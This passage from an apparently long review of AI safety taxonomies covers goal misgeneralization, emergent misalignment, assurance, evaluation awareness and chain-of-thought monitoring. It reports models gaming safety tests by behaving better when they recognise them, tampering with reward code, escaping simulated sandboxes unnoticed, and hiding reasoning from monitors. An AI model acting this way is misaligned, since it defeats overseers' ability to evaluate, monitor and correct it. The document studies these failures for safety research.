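They reply that the unfairness is deliberate. Real reward functions will contain mistakes, so the worlds show how such mistakes appear in an agent's behaviour, and designers need agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. They also think the task is less hopeless than it sounds, because an agent could learn the reward from human feedback or demonstrations, or ask about situations it has not yet visited. An agent that learns about the garden from several sources might notice that what it sees from inside the bucket disagrees with the rest. Tuning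 an agent to the hidden scores of these worlds would not count as a solution.

This is a good defence of the research programme, but it also implies that A2C and Rainbow failed the specification problems because they lacked information, not skill. No amount of extra training on R would have supplied that information.

Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should prioritise specification over robustness. Robustness problems tend to correct themselves, since an agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, but an agent has no reason to repair a faulty reward. This argument assumes that an agent with a robustness problem is still trying to maximise R.

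### Distributional shift as a failure of belief

That assumption was natural in 2016. Amodei and colleagues described distributional shift as training on one distribution of inputs, p₀, and deployment on another, p*. They wanted a model to often perform well on p* and to detect when it was performing badly. Detection mattered because models tend to be confident when they are wrong. An agent running a power grid might overload it because it was wrongly confident that some region was short of electricity.

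Several remedies came from statistics. One weights each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that the training data resemble the conditions of use. If accented speech makes up 5% of the training recordings but 50% of what users say, each accented recording counts 0.5/0.05 = 10 times. The weights become very large when the two distributions are far apart, and no weight helps if the training set contains no accented speech at all. The method also assumes that the right output for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled examples from the new conditions. Amodei and colleagues also suggested training on many distributions, estimating a model's error rate without labels, and having the model ask people for help when its inputs look unfamiliar.

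All of this treats the failure as mistaken belief or poor skill. That fits the lava agents, because they behaved erratically and achieved nothing.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

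The reward was correct throughout, so R equals R* and the rule classifies this as a robustness problem. But unlike the lava agents, which were confused, these agents competently pursued a wrong goal in new conditions. When this happens despite a correct training reward, it is called goal misgeneralization. It is easy to distinguish from reward hacking because an agent that hacks its reward scores highly on R, while an agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

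The training levels were very diverse, but none of them distinguished "reach the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, including those that could open nothing. Collecting keys was probably easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests and usually led to opening one.

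Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ, one on which it is pursuing some goal and one on which it is following fixed habits:

test reward is low, and p(τ | goal-directed) > p(τ | habit)

In a gridworld small enough to calculate both, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed if it headed for the goal's old position, and about 0.07 if it had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the world gets larger.

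"Goal" is also a less precise term than the formula suggests, because the CoinRun agent learned two different wrong goals. Its critic, which predicted future reward, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor, which chose the agent's moves, ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

### When competence makes things worse

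*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Its main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own reward. It scored much worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have got by standing still.

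The usual remedies for poor generalisation may therefore backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the first model would probably make the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

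Goal misgeneralization also undermines the claim that robustness problems correct themselves. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent learned continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first, getting better at chopping earned it more reward. The agent then felled nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it corrected itself by learning restraint. But when the experimenters allowed regrowth to stop altogether, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. An agent whose training has ended cannot correct itself either, because low reward no longer changes it.

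More varied training helps if the designer knows what to vary. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. It learns to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever the user prefers. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. A system could also keep several goals that fit the data and consult a person when they conflict, though it may ask too often to be useful if all the goals must agree before it acts.

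*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst regret across levels instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the agent's own. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that gets within 1% of the best average may well produce it. But its regret in the unusual level can be the full 10 points, so minimising the worst regret requires doing well there too. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst regret. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the policy that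 the theory describes. They also work only if training can generate the unusual level.

### One failure under two labels

Researchers have not agreed on where goal misgeneralization belongs. Shah, Varma and colleagues call it a strict subset of robustness failures. Three years later, Google DeepMind's safety plan, also with Rohin Shah as first author, traced misalignment to flawed specifications. In the plan, an incorrect specification leads to specification gaming, and an underspecified one leads to goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the terms differently, saying that under-specification often causes goal misspecification, which it distinguishes from goal misgeneralization.

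The disagreement is partly about what R includes. If R is a program that can score any CoinRun level, it was complete, but the training levels did not reveal it. If R is only the feedback the agent received, that feedback was consistent with both "reach the coin" and "go right", so the designer did not fully specify the goal.

One of the maze experiments strongly supports the second reading. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is an error only if the designer cared more about shape than colour, and nothing in training established which mattered more.

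With language models the doubt is more practical. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, is a fairly clear case of goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed it ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then did the sum. Given 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, it asked "What's 6?" They are less sure about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If the people who rated its answers had seen few such requests, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would also be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, and if they preferred the harmful answers, the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were inconsistent, so the case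 remains unresolved.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known recent failures of generalisation start from deliberately flawed training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, without telling the users. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't show it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on insecure code didn't show it either when users had requested the code for a benign educational purpose. The broader misbehaviour that Anthropic found after reward hacking is another instance of emergent misalignment.

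In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the data need not involve code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in another OpenAI model, o3-mini, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

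They looked for that representation by splitting GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and checking which ones grew stronger after the bad training. They named the most influential feature the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn patterns of behaviour from text and can act like different types of people. On this account, training on bad advice makes a careless or malicious character more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of one million web documents linked the features to stories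 about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a generally evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the model's internal activity before any harmful training. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

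Li and colleagues also tested whether all such models share one internal direction for misalignment. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing a bad-medical-advice model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%.

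This is good evidence against a complete change of personality, because such a change should not depend so much on how closely a question resembles the training data. It doesn't rule out persona features that respond more strongly to some questions than to others. The scores are also noisy, since the AI judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

Other researchers have questioned how stable emergent misalignment is. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length. This casts some doubt on quick repairs, though they used different models and data from Wang and colleagues.

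The most careful measurements so far come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They count misalignment as emergent only if it appears outside the subject of the training data and reflects more than a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ after it, the score is

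Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise in deception from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible increase. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need careful interpretation, because Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture. Each combination had only one training run.

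Deception rose in every model. With the insecure-code dataset, discrimination rose too, but the average rate of misaligned answers to the original study's eight questions was 0.00. Models with the same overall rate often differed a lot in what they did wrong.

### A third term

The gridworld rule compares what the designers wrote with what they wanted, but leaves out what the system learned. Langosco and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, R′, which is the reward the system appears to be maximising. Adding R′ to the comparison distinguishes the cases. The 2022 paper similarly distinguishes ideal, design and revealed objectives, following DeepMind's 2018 scheme.

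| Case | Is R what the designers wanted? | Does R′ match R in new conditions? | Is the system still competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushed into a corner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moved bridge over lava | Yes | No clear R′ | No |
| Moved coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insecure code | No | No | Mostly |

The distinction between specification and robustness therefore still holds, but robustness failures have to be split into failures of capability and failures of goals. The two need different fixes, and the claim that robustness problems correct themselves is plausible only for failures of capability. Goal misgeneralization is a robustness failure in the broad sense, since the system stops behaving as intended when conditions change, but that label is a poor guide to fixing it.

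Emergent misalignment is harder to place because two things go wrong. Rewarding insecure code is a specification fault, at least if the designers wanted secure code. But nobody rewarded the model for recommending a bank robbery, so giving that advice is not a way to score highly on R. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for such combinations, in which a developer gives a system an imperfect goal and the system generalises badly from it. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier example in which models trained where they could get away with minor gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

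It is unclear whether an emergently misaligned model has a goal at all. Its misbehaviour varies with the wording of the question, and Li and colleagues changed it substantially by adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt. R′ may be better understood here as a pattern of behaviour than as an objective. *Follow the Gradient* summarises one explanation for emergent misalignment, which is that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. This resembles the account of CoinRun in which "go right" was easier to learn than "reach the coin".

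Two results suggest that R′ can change even when the fault in R stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful datasets in a different format without changing their content, and found that the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Similarly, inoculation prompting can limit how far misbehaviour spreads without changing what the developer rewards or wants, so comparing R with R* would give the same result with or without the prompt.

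## DeepMind's 2018 scheme and the addition of assurance

The gridworld designers could calculate R* exactly because they had written it and could see every move the agent made. Nobody can watch a product with millions of users that closely, so people have to find out what it does before they can compare that with what its designers wanted. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team made this work a separate category, called assurance. Their post, the first on the team's new blog, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The description below draws on independent accounts rather than the post itself. The fullest are from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology for policymakers.

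### Three versions of the same task

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain the scheme's central distinction with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, namely that the mug arrives on time and nothing breaks. The design specification is the substitute the designer builds into the system, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world. In the earlier notation, these are roughly U, R and R′.

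If the formula doesn't mention the coffee in the mug, the robot may tip the mug sideways to carry it faster. The design then falls short of the ideal, and specification research tries to close that gap by finding better ways to state or learn what people want. If the formula penalises collisions but the robot trained in daylight, it may still knock over a glass at dusk. The behaviour then falls short of the design, and robustness research tries to close that gap. Assurance involves finding out how far the behaviour is from the ideal and keeping a way to stop the robot while somebody repairs the cause, but it doesn't close either gap itself.

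Rudner and Toner apply the distinction less strictly, discussing the whole gap between the ideal and revealed specifications under specification. This suits one of their examples, a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from the CVs of people Amazon had already hired, so it favoured similar applicants and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool behaved as its flawed design implied, but an outsider who saw only a few odd ratings could not have ruled out a robustness fault, such as a sound tool failing on unfamiliar wording. Even Amazon's engineers took several months to discover the pattern.

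Inverse reward design, one of the remedies they describe, also falls under both specification and robustness. The system treats its objective as evidence about what people want rather than as definitive. A robot whose objective never mentioned carpets would be unsure whether it may spill coffee on one, and would take more care. The method addresses a fault in the specification by making the system more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which is robustness.

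### What assurance added

The 2016 list excluded transparency and included detection only among the remedies for particular faults. The 2018 scheme grouped both under assurance. Unlike the 2016 headings, assurance also covers failures of human supervision, such as the operator's inattention before the Tempe crash.

Adding assurance also brought the taxonomy closer to sorting research by intervention. Specification and robustness research change the system, while assurance research changes what people know about it and can do about it. "Specification" and "robustness" can each refer to a fault or to the work of repairing it, but "assurance" more naturally refers to work.

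In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) credit the framework to Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team and illustrate it with fictional disasters. In one, an example of a robustness failure, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and an electricity company's software responds by shutting down power stations. A year later, in an example of a specification failure, the company's new software pursues high prices during a heat wave and wears out the turbines because its objective ignores wear.

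Their failures of assurance are different because they involve breakdowns in human oversight. In one, a program that directs ambulances in New York starts sending them to only a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The human dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the program's strange decisions have always worked out before. In another, a ship's vision system misses floating debris on a foggy night when no crew member is on watch. In a third, a plane's autopilot misreads a wiring fault and then weakens the pilots' attempts to correct it.

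In each of these accidents, something else had to go wrong before anyone needed assurance, so an investigator who sorts accidents by fault would have to give each one two labels. This matters less to someone who sorts research by what it does, because teaching dispatchers to question a program is different work from repairing it.

### Three definitions

The organisations that took up assurance did not agree on what it meant, and CSET alone published two versions in 2021.

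| Source | What assurance should establish |
|---|---|
| CSET's overview of AI safety | Human operators can easily analyse and understand the system |
| Arnold and Toner | People can adequately monitor and control the system during operation |
| Glossary of the Singapore Consensus | The system performs as intended |

Understanding a system, being able to stop it, and having it behave as intended are separate properties. A trading program made of ten simple rules is easy to understand but may do its damage before anyone can react. A neural network that nobody understands can still have a reliable off switch. A system may also perform as intended without anyone being able to explain why, or to intervene if it stopped doing so.

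CSET's series of briefs then narrowed the term "assurance" further. The brief on it, also by Rudner and Toner (2021), is entirely about interpretability, which they present as a means to assurance. One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier. One such map showed that a network recognised a sailboat partly from the ocean in the picture. Rudner and Toner point out that these tools give only a partial view of a system, and that pictures of what a network detects don't help an operator judge whether it is accurate, fair or reliable. Someone could therefore do a lot of interpretability research and still provide little assurance.

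A year later, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) measured research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It found eight clusters of papers, according to Acharya's summary (2022). The paper used "interpretability" in place of assurance and "reward learning" in place of specification, perhaps because the narrower terms are easier to find in a database. These categories left no obvious place for research on testing or supervising a system that nobody can interpret.

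Safety engineers see the relationship the other way round. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* asks how interpretable machine learning needs to be to provide assurance, which makes interpretability one of several inputs to assurance. Interpretability can help people work out what went wrong in an accident, or predict and prevent future ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats greater assurance about AI behaviour as something the field promises, not as another name for it.

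The Singapore glossary goes furthest in the other direction. Under its definition, assurance requires appropriate specification, design, implementation, verification and validation (which Russell and colleagues called validity). This makes assurance a process that includes specification rather than a category beside it. The glossary also puts monitoring and intervention under a separate term, control, so the ambulance dispatchers' failure would move to that category.

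### One calculation in two categories

DeepMind's own research soon spanned more than one of the scheme's categories. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification and describe three ways to deal with bugs: search for them, train the system to avoid them, and prove that there are none.

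Testers have to search for the worst cases, because random tests mostly measure average performance. Some of DeepMind's agents matched people on average at navigating simulated mazes, yet failed completely in a few surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced those mazes. An adversarial search, which looks for situations likely to cause failure, took minutes to find problems that would otherwise have taken days to uncover or gone unnoticed.

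Researchers can use interval bound propagation to prove something about inputs that nobody has tested. They give the network a range of inputs and calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce. For example, a tiny network might output 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The output must then lie between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. If the specification requires an output above 1, the network meets it for every input in the range.

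The bounds can be wider than the true range. For x between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x anywhere from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A network may therefore be safe even if the proof fails, but a successful proof is reliable.

Because computers can calculate these bounds quickly, developers can also use them in training to reduce the network's worst possible violation. The calculation counts as assurance when developers use it to check a finished network and as robustness research when they use it to improve one. This overlap does no harm, because training can satisfy a valid bound only by producing a network that meets the specification.

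### How assurance divided

Most of the work that the 2018 scheme would call assurance now has narrower names, such as interpretability, evaluations and monitoring. Evaluations test a model, usually before release, and monitoring tracks its behavior in use. Monitoring became a main category in the 2021 taxonomy. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can combine evidence from all three.

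The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since recombined several branches under the name of oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigations after incidents. The team interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, its memory, and training that makes it honest. Their main conclusion was that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without intervention.

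AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is very close to the older idea of assurance. That idea has therefore lasted, although researchers have divided its tasks and seldom group them all under the original name.

### Guarantees in place of tests

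Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A test result also holds only while conditions stay the same. A driverless car that covers a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

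Even if conditions don't change, "probably" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing a million-mile test without a failure. The test would have to be about three million miles long to cut that chance to 5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components instead. A world model, W, describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, S, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies S as long as the world behaves as W describes. When a complete proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead establish a limit on risk:

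P(the system violates S, given W) ≤ ε

For the ambulance program, W would cover traffic, emergencies and hospital beds, and S might require that no hospital receive more patients than it can treat. Setting ε at one in 10,000 per day would allow about one violation every 27 years.

S and the verifier correspond to specification and assurance in DeepMind's scheme. Robustness has no component of its own because the guarantee has to cover every condition that W includes. Like the earlier guarantee that Russell and colleagues described, this one fails if its assumptions about the world are false, which makes W the weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues require W to include every future effect relevant to S and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Engineers can attempt such a model for a machine with a narrow job, but it is hard to imagine one for an agent that can write software and use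 the internet.

The approach does have one clear advantage over testing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could detect features unique to a test environment and behave well only there. A proof that covers all inputs would not depend on whether the system could detect the test.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2024 that warning rested largely on theory. By 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, had become a practical difficulty. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of how aligned the model was, because the model so often remarked on being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI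 is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

More testing doesn't correct the error that arises when an agent behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 10% = 2%. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would make the evaluators more confident in the 2% figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

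An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that such effects can be large. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

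Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did, and correct and incorrect stated purposes changed success in opposite directions. Some models may therefore do badly because they have guessed the wrong purpose.

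Evaluators therefore can't simply assume that a model is somewhat worse than its test results. OpenAI, where Hsu and Arnesen work, has sensibly started to track the gap directly. But the comparison requires data from real use, so it comes too late to inform a first release, and it covers only behaviour that people can detect outside the test.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Monitoring a system during real work avoids the need for a convincing test. Much of the monitoring of current models relies on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this method because written reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave. It also called the method imperfect and fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

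*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile because it depends on five conditions all holding. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is weak or colludes with the model. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Some evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide things there. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence &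 Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

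AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results measure whether models can escape when told to, not how often they would try unprompted.

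OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, suggests that the decline is partly a by-product of ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after pre-training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This matters because monitorability is central to OpenAI's safety cases.

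### When the system reacts to the check

DeepMind's scheme separates assurance from the other two kinds of work, in the same way that inspecting a bridge can be separated from repairing it. An engineer can use a test load to learn how a bridge will carry lorries, because the bridge responds to the weight in the same way whether or not it is being tested. Different people can therefore do the inspection and the repairs.

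A model may recognise a check and behave differently while it lasts. Even if the model never recognises the check, training can fit the model to it, because developers keep the versions that pass. Either way, a good result may not show how the system behaves when nobody is checking. The people responsible for assurance then have to influence how the system is trained, so their work is no longer separate from specification and robustness. Interval bounds avoid this problem, but training against an AI monitor's verdicts can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

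Faults elsewhere in training can damage a check even when nobody trains against it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly specified rewards make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A gap between the ideal and design specifications can therefore weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main tools for finding such gaps.

Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output, measured as mutual information. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. But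 developers have to specify and train monitorability as one more behaviour, and they would still need evidence from outside the written reasoning to know whether the training had worked.

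## The 2021 split into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt released *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in September 2021. The paper divided machine-learning (ML) safety research into four main areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. DeepMind's 2018 scheme had treated monitoring as one part of assurance. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 list, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe their paper as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems.

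### A formula for risk

The rule behind the four areas is easiest to see in a footnote to the appendix, where Hendrycks and colleagues break risk into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here hazard means how common the danger is, exposure means how much contact there is with it, and vulnerability means how much harm that contact does. The paper's example is a wet floor. Suppose a corridor is wet on 20 days a year, 50 people cross it on each of those days, and 1 crossing in 100 ends in a fall. That makes 20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 falls a year. A fan could halve the number of wet days, a warning sign could halve the number of people who cross, and shoes with better grip could halve the chance of falling. Any one of these would cut falls to 5 a year, and all three would cut them to 1.25.

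Robustness reduces vulnerability, and monitoring reduces exposure. Alignment reduces hazards in the model, and systemic safety reduces hazards in its surroundings. The formula has three factors but the taxonomy has four areas, because Hendrycks and colleagues split the hazard factor by location. The taxonomy therefore classifies research both by what researchers do to a hazard and by where the hazard is.

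The AI system's role also differs between areas. In robustness research it is exposed to hazards, while in alignment research it is the source of them. A later post that Hendrycks co-wrote makes this explicit by defining robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from sources other than the model, and alignment as reducing hazards that result from models pursuing the wrong goals. These definitions work well as long as people can tell whether a hazard came from the model or from something else.

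### Twelve problems

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the four areas into 12 problems and, for each problem, suggest research that people could start or continue within a few years.

| Area | Problem | Example of the research they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare, extreme events | Simulated data that imitate events too rare to appear in ordinary training data |
| Robustness | Adversaries | Defences against attacks whose form nobody knows in advance |
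| Monitoring | Anomalies and malicious use | Detectors that warn operators without too many false alarms |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Models that state their confidence accurately and assert only what they believe |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | Tools for finding backdoors and unexpected capabilities |
| Alignment | Value learning | Recommender systems that serve users' wellbeing instead of engagement |
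| Alignment | Turning values into action | Agents that don't replace their main objective with secondary ones |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Regular tests of learned reward functions for loopholes |
| Alignment | Value clarification | Systems that find flaws in stated objectives, starting with philosophy olympiad questions |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Agents that prefer reversible actions |
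| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | Systems that detect intruders and repair insecure code |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | Forecasts and advice for leaders in a crisis |

Rare events are hard because even simple concepts have many unusual cases. A stop sign may be tilted or partly hidden, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Informed decision-making is on the list because a reliable technology can still be dangerous in the wrong institutions. Nuclear weapons worked dependably during the Cold War, but misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls.

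Of the 2016 headings, side effects became unintended consequences, reward hacking became proxy gaming, and distributional shift moved to robustness. Safe exploration lost its heading and was reduced to a suggestion that systems learn to obey constraints, citing the work behind Safety Gym. Scalable oversight also lost its heading, though the advice on proxy gaming includes building systems to verify statements that people can't check in a reasonable time.

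Interpretability is not a heading either. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that the paper picks out more tractable and neglected problems, such as honesty and the detection of unexpected abilities, instead of calling broadly for interpretability. Some researchers who advised the team thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical.

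### Three versions of the wording

The names and short descriptions of the last two areas changed as Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper.

| Version | Alignment | The fourth area |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Steering ML systems | External Safety |
| Intermediate | Reducing inherent model hazards | Systemic Safety in the abstract ("reducing systemic hazards"), but still External Safety in the section about it |
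| Final | Steering ML systems | Systemic Safety throughout ("reducing deployment hazards") |

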